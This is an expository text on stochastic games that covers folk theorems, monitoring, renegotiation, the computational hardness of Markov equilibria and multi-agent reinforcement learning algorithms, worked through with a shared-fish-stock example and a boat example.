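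With three or more players, mutual minmaxing may be impossible, so the players instead reward those who carried out the punishment. These rewards require the set of feasible payoffs to have full dimension, meaning that one player's payoff can change without the others' changing in lockstep. A common-reward game fails this condition because punishing one player punishes all of them.

### What changes when there are states

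In a stochastic game, a deviation can also change the state, and therefore what the agents can still gain or threaten. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that the folk theorem still holds despite this "much richer set of deviation possibilities". According to *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014), he assumes that the long-run feasible payoffs and the minmax values do not depend on the initial state, and that the feasible set has full dimension. Agents observe the state and one another's actions. Under these conditions, patient agents can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, every feasible list of average payoffs above the minmax values, from any starting state.

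In a Markov game, patience has two effects. It makes future punishments count, as in a repeated game, and it makes the time spent in any one state negligible compared with the whole future. The first effect can occur without the second. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, let agents act more and more often while discounting and the speed of state changes per unit of time stay fixed. The agents can then react almost instantly, but they may be stuck in a bad state long enough to matter to them. Pęski and Wiseman still obtain a folk theorem, but they define the feasible and minmax payoffs differently.

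The assumption about initial states holds if no single player can prevent play from eventually reaching any given state. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) calls such games irreducible. The shared stock meets this condition because either agent can empty it by taking and neither can stop it from refilling. The minmax value per step is 1/(1 + γ) from Full and γ/(1 + γ) from Empty, and both approach 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

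Irreversible moves can destroy cooperation no matter how patient the agents are. Suppose an agent that takes while the other restrains can fence off the stock and collect 5 at every step from then on. Deviating is then worth 5/(1 − γ) and restraint 3/(1 − γ), so deviating is better for every γ below 1. The other agent cannot punish the deviator, because nothing it does can hold the deviator's payoff below 5.

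Irreversibility doesn't always make cooperation harder, though. If an Empty stock never recovers, the trigger policy sustains cooperation for γ above about 0.42, a slightly lower threshold than before, because a player who deviates risks losing everything. Cooperation is possible here even though the folk theorem doesn't cover this game, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

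### When agents can't see who did what

Suppose the agents see only the stock, not each other's actions or any catch. An Empty stock still means that someone took, but a lone taker escapes notice half the time. If both agents restrain until the stock is first Empty and then take forever, taking once is worth 5 + 0.9 · (½ · 30 + ½ · 4.74), or about 20.6. The threat still deters taking at γ = 0.9, but the minimum γ rises from 0.44 to about 0.60.

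If a storm empties the stock one time in ten even when both agents show restraint, the agents will eventually punish each other for a loss neither caused. The rule remains an equilibrium at γ = 0.9, but its value to each agent drops from 30 to about 18.

The agents in this version also can't tell which of them took, because the stock is equally likely to empty whoever takes. This matters because *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) gives a general theorem for repeated games with hidden actions, and its central condition is that deviations by different players lead to different probabilities of what everyone observes. The others can then punish the likely culprit and compensate another player. If they can't tell who probably deviated, they have to make everyone worse off.

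Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011) extended this to stochastic games, where the next state can serve as evidence of how players acted. The working version, *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2009), gives an example with two players and two states, where only one player acts in each state. That player can give both players 1, or give the other 3 and get nothing. The other player does not see the choice. If the choice does not affect the odds of the next state, there is no way to reward generosity, and the only equilibrium payoff is 1 each. If it does affect the odds, patient players can average up to 1.5 each without any other information.

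The state may also be hidden. Yamamoto (2014), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, proved a folk theorem for players who see only their payoffs and noisy public information about the state, provided they have a public randomizing device.

### A known last step

The trigger policy also needs an uncertain or infinite horizon. If the last step is known, both agents take from a Full stock in that step whatever happened before, so the threat to take then can't deter either of them. In the step before, taking therefore affects later payoffs only through the stock. Since both agents will take in the last step anyway, a Full stock is worth at most 1 more than an Empty one. Taking raises the probability of depletion by ½, so it reduces the agent's expected later payoff by at most ½ and increases its immediate payoff by at least 1. Both agents therefore take in that step too, and the same reasoning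 applies to every earlier step. It also applies to the slowly recovering stock, where an infinite horizon made mutual restraint an equilibrium even in stationary policies.

Fudenberg and Maskin note that cooperation seems likely in practice when a game is repeated a large but finite number of times. One explanation is that players aren't sure of each other's motives. If there is even a small probability that a player is "irrational" in a suitable way, others may cooperate for most of a long game to avoid provoking that player. But Fudenberg and Maskin showed that different kinds of irrationality can produce payoffs close to any that the folk theorem allows, so this explanation predicts little unless we know which kind to expect. Earlier work had also found that some games with several one-shot equilibria allow cooperation before a known end, because players can make the equilibrium they play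 at the end depend on earlier behaviour.

### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

Subgame perfection only guarantees that no agent gains by abandoning a punishment *alone*. After someone takes from the shared stock, the trigger policy leaves each agent with about 5, when each could get close to 30 if both resumed cooperating. If they can talk, they have good reason to agree to this, but an agent that expects to be forgiven will take from the stock again.

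Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore add a requirement. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another of its continuations, reached after a different history. The trigger policy does not meet this requirement.

A milder policy passes it, if we compare continuations that start from the same state. After one agent takes, it does penance: the next time the stock is Full, it restrains while the other takes, and then both go back to restraining. At γ = 0.9, the values from Full are:

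| Continuation | Offender | Other agent |
|---|---|---|
| normal play | 30 | 30 |
| penance | 25.65 | 30.65 |
| trigger punishment | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The injured agent now prefers punishing to forgiving, so it won't agree to skip the punishment. Taking during normal play is worth 26.9, less than the 30 from restraining. An offender that takes during its penance has to start the penance over, and gets 21.8 instead of 25.65. An injured agent that declines to take has to do penance itself, and gets 26.1 instead of 30.65.

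Farrell and Maskin show that similar punishments work for a range of payoffs in repeated games, but that renegotiation rules out some cooperative outcomes in many games. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found an incorrect step in the proof and repaired it under slightly stronger conditions. There is still no standard way to model renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version of their concept, which also compares an equilibrium with rival ones, sometimes leaves no equilibrium. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* makes renegotiation part of the model and finds that some outcomes always survive it.

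### Agreements that last while they pay

An arrangement like the trigger policy is a self-enforcing agreement. Radner and Dutta's *Self-Enforcing Climate-Change Treaties* defines a self-enforcing treaty as one that each country has an interest in keeping if it expects the others to keep it, and models it as a Nash equilibrium of a dynamic game. No world government exists to enforce a binding agreement. In Dutta and Radner (2002), *A Strategic Analysis of Global Warming*, the state is the stock of greenhouse gases, and countries emit too much for the same reason that the two agents take too much. The paper then examines how far simple sanctions can lower emissions.

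Such an agreement depends on the incentives at every step. At the shared stock, an agent that restrains itself expects 30, and one that takes expects its immediate reward plus 4.5. If a lone taker's reward rises from 5 to more than 25.5, for example because the price of fish jumps, the agent takes. It does so even if it promised not to and both agents had foreseen the jump. The same happens if the probability of continuing falls below 4/9. An enforceable agreement, which cooperative game models assume, would hold in both cases.

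The folk theorem also does not determine which agreement the agents will reach. They can mix mutual restraint with periods in which only agent 1 takes. If agent 1 takes for three-quarters of a long run while agent 2 always restrains, agent 1 averages 3.25 per step and agent 2 averages 0.75. Agent 2 still gets more than the ½ it would average under mutual taking, so the threat of mutual taking sustains this arrangement if both agents are patient enough. The same threat also sustains wasteful arrangements, in which both agents average barely more than ½.

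As in the example of the slowly recovering stock, policies from different equilibria can conflict. If agent 1 follows the lopsided arrangement and agent 2 follows the original trigger policy, agent 2 treats agent 1's first catch as a violation and starts taking. Agent 1 then treats agent 2's taking as a violation, and both keep taking forever.

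## Why equilibria are hard to compute

Folk theorems describe the payoffs that equilibria can support, but predicting what agents will do requires their policies. Finding just one equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation, even when every reward and transition probability is known. Two-player zero-sum games are the main exception, because Shapley's proof that they have a value also gives a way to compute it.

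### Shapley's method for zero-sum games

The method keeps a guess V(s) of agent 1's value from each state and improves it in rounds. Each round has two steps.

1. For each state s, build a matrix game. The cell for joint action a contains r₁(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), which is agent 1's reward now plus the discounted guess for what follows.
2. Replace V(s) with the value of this matrix game, the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself. Linear programming finds it quickly.

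Take the zero-sum version of the shared stock, in which each agent's reward is its lead over the other. By symmetry, the true value is 0 from both states. Suppose we wrongly guess 10 for Full and 0 for Empty. The matrix for Full is then:

| | Agent 2 restrains | Agent 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 restrains | 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 | −5 + 0.9 · 5 = −0.5 |
| Agent 1 takes | 5 + 0.9 · 5 = 9.5 | 0 + 0.9 · 0 = 0 |

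Agent 1 does better by taking, whichever column agent 2 picks, and agent 2 keeps the number lower by taking, whichever row agent 1 picks, so the new guess for Full is 0. An Empty stock gives no reward and is Full in the next step, so the new guess for Empty is 0.9 times the old guess for Full, or 0.9 · 10 = 9. Another round gives 8.1 for Full and 0 for Empty. The largest error has gone from 10 to 9 to 8.1.

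The error shrinks by at least the factor γ in every round of every such game because of discounting, which Fink's proof also uses. If two guesses differ by at most d, the corresponding cells of their matrix games differ by at most γd. Agent 1 can then keep its old policy and lose at most γd of what it could guarantee, so the value of the matrix game also changes by at most γd. An update with this property is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, a guess that the update leaves unchanged, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. Here the fixed point is the true value, and playing the matrix game optimally in each state gives a stationary equilibrium.

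Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and about 4,600 when it is 0.999. Farina notes that the zero-sum problem is tractable if γ stays away from 1 and an approximate equilibrium is enough, but that the general case is open.

Zero-sum games can be tractable even where Shapley's update is unavailable. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) studies convex Markov games, whose payoffs cannot be split into a reward now and a value later. It shows that two players who each adjust their policies in small steps, with a suitable correction to the payoff, reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the required accuracy.

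### What goes wrong with general rewards

In a general-sum game, each cell contains one number per agent, and the matrix game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. For the slowly recovering stock, which refills with probability ½ at each step, suppose we guess that each agent's value is 10 from Full and 7 from Empty. The matrix for Full is:

| | Agent 2 restrains | Agent 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
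| Agent 1 restrains | 12, 12 | 7.65, 12.65 |
| Agent 1 takes | 12.65, 7.65 | 7.3, 7.3 |

This matrix game has three equilibria. Agent 1 gets 12.65 in the equilibrium where only it takes, 7.65 in the one where only agent 2 takes, and about 9.17 in the one where both randomize. Any of these payoffs could be agent 1's next estimate for Full.

A fixed rule for picking an equilibrium removes the ambiguity, but the update still isn't a contraction. In the same game, if the guess is 30 for Full and about 24.5 for Empty, restraint is the better action whatever the other agent does, and the update returns the same values. If the guess is about 3.8 for Full and 3.1 for Empty, taking is the better action, and the update again returns the same values. A contraction would have moved these two guesses closer together.

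Value iteration, which computes the values of actions (Q-values), can fail even when a game has only one stationary equilibrium. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed that no value iteration method can find stationary equilibria in general-sum games, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* by Deng, Li and colleagues. These methods fail because an equilibrium policy may depend on more than the Q-values.

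This can happen in a small game where two agents share a boat. The state is which agent has the boat, and that agent either keeps it or hands it over. The holder earns 1 for keeping the boat and nothing for handing it over. Agent 1 also gets 4 whenever agent 2 keeps the boat, and agent 2 gets 4 whenever agent 1 hands it over. The discount factor is 0.9.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If agent 2 always keeps the boat, agent 1 wants to hand it over. But if agent 1 always hands it over, agent 2 wants to hand it back so that it can collect the 4 again. If agent 2 always hands it back, agent 1 prefers to keep it, and then agent 2 would keep it too. In the only stationary equilibrium, agent 1 hands the boat over with probability of about 0.37 and agent 2 with probability of about 0.58. The action values are:

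| Current action | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 keeps | 10 | 10 |
| agent 1 hands over | 10 | 13 |
| agent 2 keeps | 14 | 10 |
| agent 2 hands over | 9 | 10 |

Each agent is indifferent between its own two actions, so its action values don't determine how often it should choose each one. If agent 2 also gets 0.5 whenever agent 1 has the boat at the end of a step, all eight action values stay the same, but agent 1 now hands the boat over with a probability of only about 0.19. A method that derives policies from action values alone must choose the same policy in both games, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

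If we start value iteration from zero in the original boat game, it never settles. Each round adds one step to the time remaining, and the best choices are:

| Steps left | Agent 1 with the boat | Agent 2 with the boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | hands over | keeps |
| 3 | hands over | hands over |
| 4 | keeps | hands over |
| 5 | keeps | keeps |

The pattern then repeats every four steps. If both agents follow this cycle forever, in the order the steps count down, they are in equilibrium because neither gains by changing its action at any point. In this cyclic equilibrium, the policies depend on the position in the cycle as well as on the state.

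### The easy case: working back from a last step

When the game has a known last step, backward induction finds an equilibrium without any need for convergence. Farina describes the procedure, which starts with V = 0 after the last step and treats each earlier step t as a matrix game with payoffs

Fᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ,ₜ₊₁(s′).

An equilibrium of this matrix game gives the policy for state s at step t, and the payoffs at that equilibrium give Vᵢ,ₜ(s). If the matrix game has several equilibria, any of them works, because the policies for later steps are already fixed.

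For example, take the variant of the original stock where nets tangle, without discounting. The payoffs in Full are:

| Actions in Full | Last step | One step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| both restrain | 3, 3 | 5.67, 5.67 |
| only agent 1 takes | 5, 0 | 6.33, 1.33 |
| both take | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

In the last step, the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff puts probability 1/3 on mutual restraint and 1/3 on each of the two outcomes where one agent takes alone. Each agent's value is (3 + 5 + 0)/3, or about 2.67, starting from Full and 0 starting from Empty. Adding the expected future value to the rewards gives the right-hand column. One step earlier, the device can recommend mutual restraint with probability 5/7, because taking now also puts the last catch at risk. Each agent's value rises to about 5.14.

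The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming solves each step. The same procedure works for discounted games without a last step if we cut them off late enough. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) uses a cutoff of log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, after which the remaining rewards are at most a fraction ε of the maximum possible total. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 steps. However, the resulting policy depends on the step number, so it isn't stationary.

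### The class PPAD

Every finite discounted game has an equilibrium, so proving NP-hardness, a common way to show that a problem is hard, doesn't suit the problem of finding one. According to Deng and colleagues, finding a Markov perfect equilibrium can't be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

The class PPAD covers search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by an argument about networks of one-way arrows. Each point in such a network has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of lines, loops and isolated points. The network is enormous, but a short program can list the neighbours of any point. Given one point where a line begins, the task is to find another point where a line begins or ends. There must be one, because the first line has to stop somewhere. But if each point has a label of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ points,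 and following the line could take impractically long.

PPAD contains the problems that we can efficiently convert into End-of-the-Line, the problem of finding another endpoint in a directed graph made of paths and cycles, given one endpoint. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be efficiently converted into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, though nobody has proved that none exists. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete, and so is finding approximations to the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees.

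Deng and colleagues claim that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium of a finite discounted game is PPAD-complete, even for very high accuracy. Hardness follows from the known hardness of matrix games, which are Markov games with one state and γ = 0. Their contribution is to show that the problem is in PPAD, so adding states doesn't move it into a harder class. The proof builds on the Brouwer argument that an equilibrium exists and shows that an approximate fixed point gives an approximate equilibrium.

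In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022), Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford could not verify one step of the 2021 version of this proof. Their own two proofs cover accuracies and discount factors that aren't too extreme for the size of the game. Farina and colleagues rely on the 2023 journal version of the original result.

### Why stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard too

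Linear programming finds coarse correlated equilibria in matrix games, and backward induction finds them in games with a last step. But Daskalakis and colleagues proved that approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute, even with two players, a discount factor of ½ and a fixed error tolerance.

The hardness proof uses turn-based games, where only one agent has a choice in each state. A correlation device therefore has no simultaneous choices to coordinate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium. The proof starts from a PPAD-complete circuit problem, in which one must find a number between 0 and 1 for each wire so that every gate's constraint approximately holds. Each wire becomes a state, and its number becomes the probability that the agent controlling that state plays a certain action. Small groups of states, with suitable rewards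 and transitions, give an agent a reason to deviate whenever a gate's constraint fails. An algorithm that found equilibria would therefore also solve the circuit problem.

If the equilibrium condition must hold from every state, hardness holds for a fixed error tolerance without further assumptions. If the condition only needs to hold on average over the starting distribution, the unconditional result requires the error tolerance to shrink as the number of states grows. Hardness for a fixed tolerance then relies on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which says roughly that satisfying most of the gates is already as hard as satisfying all of them.

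Jin and colleagues independently proved hardness for turn-based games with many players, even if each player controls one state and has nonzero rewards in at most four states. The problem becomes easy if each player is rewarded only in one state that it controls, and always with the same sign. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) simplified the hardness proof for two-player turn-based games and showed that computing their exact equilibria is in PPAD. The exact complexity with three or more players remains open.

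| Problem, general rewards | Known last step | Stationary policies, no last step |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, simultaneous moves | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Nash, turn-based | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| coarse correlated | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |

In the last two rows, the difficulty comes from requiring agents to behave the same way at every visit to a state. Backward induction doesn't have to satisfy this requirement, and in the boat game it produces a cycle instead of a stationary policy.

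### One agent controls the transitions

In turn-based games, stationary coarse correlated equilibria reduce to Nash equilibria, so the turn-based proofs left open whether this is the only reason they are hard to compute. Farina and colleagues showed in July 2026 that it is not, using games in which both agents affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects the next state. These games allow real correlation, but the problem is still PPAD-complete with two agents, two actions each and any fixed discount factor from 1/16 up to 1. As before, hardness for a fixed error is unconditional if the equilibrium condition must hold from every state, and otherwise depends on the conjecture about circuits.

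The proof also builds circuits. The second agent earns 1 by matching the controller's action, so it copies the controller when the controller's choice is nearly certain. In the version that requires equilibrium from every state, the controller's immediate reward depends only on the second agent's action, so the controller chooses its own action based on the state it leads to. For a NOT gate, one action leads to the input wire's state and the other leads to a state worth ½ to the controller. If the input is 0, the input wire's state is worth at most about 0.30, so the controller picks the other action and the output is 1. If the input is 1, the input wire's state is worth at least about 0.70, so the controller picks the action that leads there and the output is 0.

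Farina and colleagues first tried to adapt Shapley's argument, treating the correlating device and the controller's possible deviation as opponents in a zero-sum game. This failed because the equilibrium conditions link different states, so there is no separate matrix game for each state. Their hardness result makes it unlikely that any such contraction argument could work. But the problem becomes tractable if a seed drawn once at the start can select whole policies for both agents.

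### What hardness implies about behaviour

If no efficient algorithm finds an equilibrium in every game, then agents cannot do so efficiently either, whether they reason in advance or learn from experience. Someone who predicts equilibrium play in a large game therefore needs a reason to think that agents will find an equilibrium in that particular game. For agents that learn without communication or shared randomness, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) also rules out polynomial-time learning of accurate coarse correlated equilibria, under a stronger assumption about PPAD.

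But these are worst-case results, proved with games built to encode circuits, so they don't show that fisheries or markets are hard to solve. We found every stationary equilibrium of the shared stock by hand, and Jin and colleagues show that turn-based games are easy to solve when the number of states is fixed. The proofs also concern highly accurate solutions. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Farina and colleagues' main construction covers errors below 1/65,536, so it doesn't rule out a fast method for rougher approximations.

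Even where computation is trivial, as in the slowly recovering stock, a prediction still has to choose among several equilibria.

Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. If every agent's policy is stationary, an analyst can hold the other agents' policies fixed, solve the MDP that remains for each agent, and measure how much that agent would gain by deviating. This works even for policies that nobody could have computed from the game's description, so it can show how far trained agents are from equilibrium.

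Equilibria are hard to compute because the agents have separate incentives. If both agents at the shared stock could bind themselves to a joint policy, they could find the one with the highest welfare by solving a single MDP whose actions are the joint actions. Standard methods solve such an MDP efficiently, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

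## Learning algorithms and what they are guaranteed to reach

The methods in the previous section start from a known game. A learning agent usually knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities and has to find out about them by acting. For a single agent, the standard method is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes the update

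Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks α at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the values of an optimal policy.

### Why the environment changes while others learn

This convergence requires rewards and transition probabilities that stay the same. But agent i's MDP depends on the other agents' policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues write it out for episode t, where an episode is one run of play from start to finish:

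rᵢᵗ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢᵗ(a₋ᵢ | s) · rᵢ(s, a)
Pᵢᵗ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢᵗ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Both sums run over the other agents' actions, weighted by their policies in that episode. When those agents learn, the weights change, and so do agent i's rewards and transitions, a problem called non-stationarity.

Suppose that agent 2 at first takes from the shared stock with probability 0.1. If agent 1 restrains, it earns 2.7 on average and the stock empties 5 per cent of the time. Once agent 2 has learned to take with probability 0.9, restraining earns agent 1 only 0.3 on average and the stock empties 45 per cent of the time. Agent 1's earlier experience came from an MDP that no longer exists. Agent 2 may also have changed its policy because of what agent 1 did.

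Early behaviour can therefore influence what the agents end up doing. With the slowly recovering stock, taking becomes the best response once the partner takes with a probability of about 0.15. Two Q-learners that begin by acting at random each face a partner that takes half the time, so each gets evidence in favour of taking, even though mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. Ganapathi Subramanian's 2023 lecture on multi-agent reinforcement learning lists simplicity as the merit of independent Q-learning and the lack of any convergence guarantee as a drawback.

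### Minimax-Q, Nash-Q and correlated-Q

The early algorithms estimated the values of joint actions, which avoided the problem of each agent's environment changing as the others learn. The reward and transition probabilities for a joint action don't depend on the agents' policies, so the algorithms only had to decide how to value the next state.

Littman's 1994 algorithm, minimax-Q, does this for two-player zero-sum games. Agent 1 updates

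Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) · Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) + α · [ r₁ + γ · V₁(s′) ],

where V₁(s′) is the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself in the matrix game with payoffs Q₁(s′, ·, ·), using random choices if necessary. This is Shapley's method with observed next states in place of known probabilities. It converges to the equilibrium values if the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do.

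In a general-sum game, minimax-Q is too pessimistic because it assumes the other agent acts to minimize the learner's reward. With the slowly recovering stock, it leads agent 1 to take every time. If its partner always restrains, agent 1 then gets 27.5 instead of the 30 it would get by restraining too.

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replaced the worst case with a Nash equilibrium. Every agent keeps a table of joint-action values for each agent, including itself, and updates all of them:

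Qⱼ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qⱼ(s, a) + α · [ rⱼ + γ · NashQⱼ(s′) ].

To find NashQⱼ(s′), the agent treats the current estimates for s′ as a matrix game, called a stage game, and computes a Nash equilibrium. NashQⱼ(s′) is agent j's expected payoff in that equilibrium. Each agent must therefore see everyone's actions and rewards, and all agents must choose the same equilibrium when there are several.

The convergence proof needs the same conditions on exploration and step sizes as minimax-Q, plus a strong condition on the stage games that arise during learning. Either every stage game must have a global optimum, a joint choice that gives each agent its highest possible payoff, or every stage game must have a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent is worse off when the others deviate. The updates must use the same type of solution throughout. Ganapathi Subramanian calls this condition "extremely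 rare to hold in practice".

The slowly recovering stock can violate this condition. With the guesses of 10 for Full and 7 for Empty from the previous section, each agent gets its highest payoff, 12.65, by taking alone, so there is no global optimum. There is no saddle point either. For example, in the equilibrium where only agent 1 takes, agent 1's payoff would drop from 12.65 to 7.3 if agent 2 also took.

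The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q in two grid games whose stage games violated the condition. Learning always converged in the first game, which has a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. They also found that agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning.

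Greenwald and Hall's correlated-Q, also from 2003, uses a correlated equilibrium of the stage game instead. Linear programming finds one quickly, and the designer can choose an equilibrium that maximizes, for example, the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off agent. But correlated-Q still derives policies from action values alone, which don't determine the stationary equilibrium of the boat game.

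These algorithms are hard to interpret as models of self-interested behaviour. The 2021 survey *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* regards most of the update rules it reviews as ways to compute a Nash equilibrium, because they involve coordination and heavy computation that self-interested agents would not naturally adopt. Shoham, Powers and Grenager had already complained in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey* (2003) that researchers were unclear about which problem they were trying to solve.

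Joint-action tables also become too large. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions but only 50 individual ones. A Nash-Q agent in this game would need almost 98 million entries for each state. More recent methods can have the same problem. Li and colleagues extend their memory-efficient version of Nash-Q from two-player zero-sum games to general-sum games with many players, but the number of samples it needs still grows with the product of the players' action counts.

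### Regret

In a different approach, each agent learns only about its own actions. The central idea is regret, the extra payoff an agent would have earned by always using the best single action, given what the others did.

In a single step of the game where nets tangle, mutual taking gives each agent −2. Suppose the agents repeat this step four times. Agent 2 restrains three times and then takes. Agent 1 restrains twice and then takes twice, earning 3 + 3 + 5 − 2 = 9. Taking every time would have earned it 5 + 5 + 5 − 2 = 13, so its regret is 4, or 1 per round.

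A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round approach zero, whatever the other agents do. One example is Hedge, which gives more probability to actions that would have done well in the past. Its total regret after T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so its average regret shrinks as 1/√T.

If every agent's average regret is at most ε, their history of play forms an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This equilibrium is equivalent to a device that picks a past round at random and tells each agent to act as it did in that round. An agent that ignores the device and always plays one fixed action gains, on average, no more than its average regret. Reaching a correlated equilibrium requires low swap regret, which also counts what an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

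This argument gives efficient learning in matrix games without any communication. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, extend the definition of regret to Markov games by comparing whole policies:

Regᵢ(T) = max over πᵢ′ of Σₜ [ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢᵗ) − Vᵢ(πᵢᵗ, π₋ᵢᵗ) ].

The sum runs over T episodes, and the values are measured from the start of an episode. An agent could in principle run Hedge with each policy as a separate action, but with ten states, ten steps and five actions, there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, deterministic policies that depend only on the state and the step.

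### V-learning, step by step

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each combination of state and step. The games have a known number of steps H, no discounting, and rewards between 0 and 1. For each state s and step h, each agent stores a value estimate Vₕ(s), a visit count, and a probability for each of its own actions. The value estimate starts at H + 1 − h, the most the agent could still earn, and the probabilities start equal.

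When an agent reaches state s at step h for the t-th time, it does the following:

1. It draws an action from its stored probabilities and observes its own reward r and the next state s′. It does not need to see what the others did.
2. It moves Vₕ(s) toward r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) plus a bonus, and caps the result at H + 1 − h. The bonus is larger for states with few visits and keeps their estimated values high, which encourages exploration. The step size is (H + 1)/(H + t).
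3. It gives the action a loss of (H − r − Vₕ₊₁(s′))/H and passes this to the no-regret algorithm for (s, h), which updates the action probabilities.

The step size is 1 on the first visit, so the first update replaces the initial guess entirely. With H = 10, the step size is still 0.1 on the hundredth visit. Recent visits therefore count more than early ones, which relied on poorer estimates for later steps.

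The no-regret algorithm in the third step solves an adversarial bandit problem. It receives only the loss of the action taken, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an adversary picks. The guarantee therefore still holds as the other agents' policies and the estimate Vₕ₊₁ change.

After K training episodes, the agents don't simply use their latest probabilities. They assemble a policy from the training history:

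1. At the start of play, they draw one training episode k at random.
2. On reaching state s at step h, they look up all the visits to s at step h before episode k. They draw one of these visits, with more weight on recent ones.
3. They play the action probabilities that they had during that visit, set k to the episode in which it happened, and continue to the next step.

This procedure goes back through the history the same way the value estimates were built. Each state's estimate combined rewards from earlier visits with the estimates for later steps at the time of those visits, so the assembled policy has approximately the value that the agents computed, apart from the bonuses.

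All agents must make the same draws, so they need a shared random seed at the start of play. They can use the same visit numbers because they all saw the same states. In the game with tangling nets, suppose that in half of the training episodes only agent 1 took, and in the other half only agent 2 did. With a shared seed, exactly one agent takes. If each agent drew its own episode, both would take a quarter of the time and their nets would tangle. Because the agents rely on shared draws, V-learning produces correlated rather than Nash equilibria in general-sum games. In two-player zero-sum games, the agents can draw separately and still get an approximate Nash equilibrium.

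With S states and at most A actions per agent, V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε in about

H⁵ · S · A / ε² episodes,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A correlated equilibrium takes about A times as many, using an algorithm with low swap regret. With ten agents and five actions each, the bound contains a factor of 5 where earlier methods had 9,765,625. The number of steps matters much more. For ten steps of the shared stock, with rewards scaled to between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.5, the formula gives 1.6 million episodes. The best known lower bound, H³ · S · A / ε², gives 16,000.

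### Why independent learning is hard without shared randomness

V-learning agents train separately but need a shared random seed afterward. If every agent had low regret during training, the history of play would itself be a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the agents could skip the final stage that uses the seed. Foster and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can give every agent low regret during training in every game.

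Their results concern sequences of policies in which the agents randomize independently within each episode. For two players whose policies depend only on the state and step, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sequence that gives both players low regret, unless all of PPAD is solvable in polynomial time. For three players, the result also covers history-dependent policies, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomized algorithms can't solve PPAD efficiently either. Both results hold even when the algorithm knows the game and controls all the players. If the game is unknown, the number of queries any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of players, regardless of its computing power.

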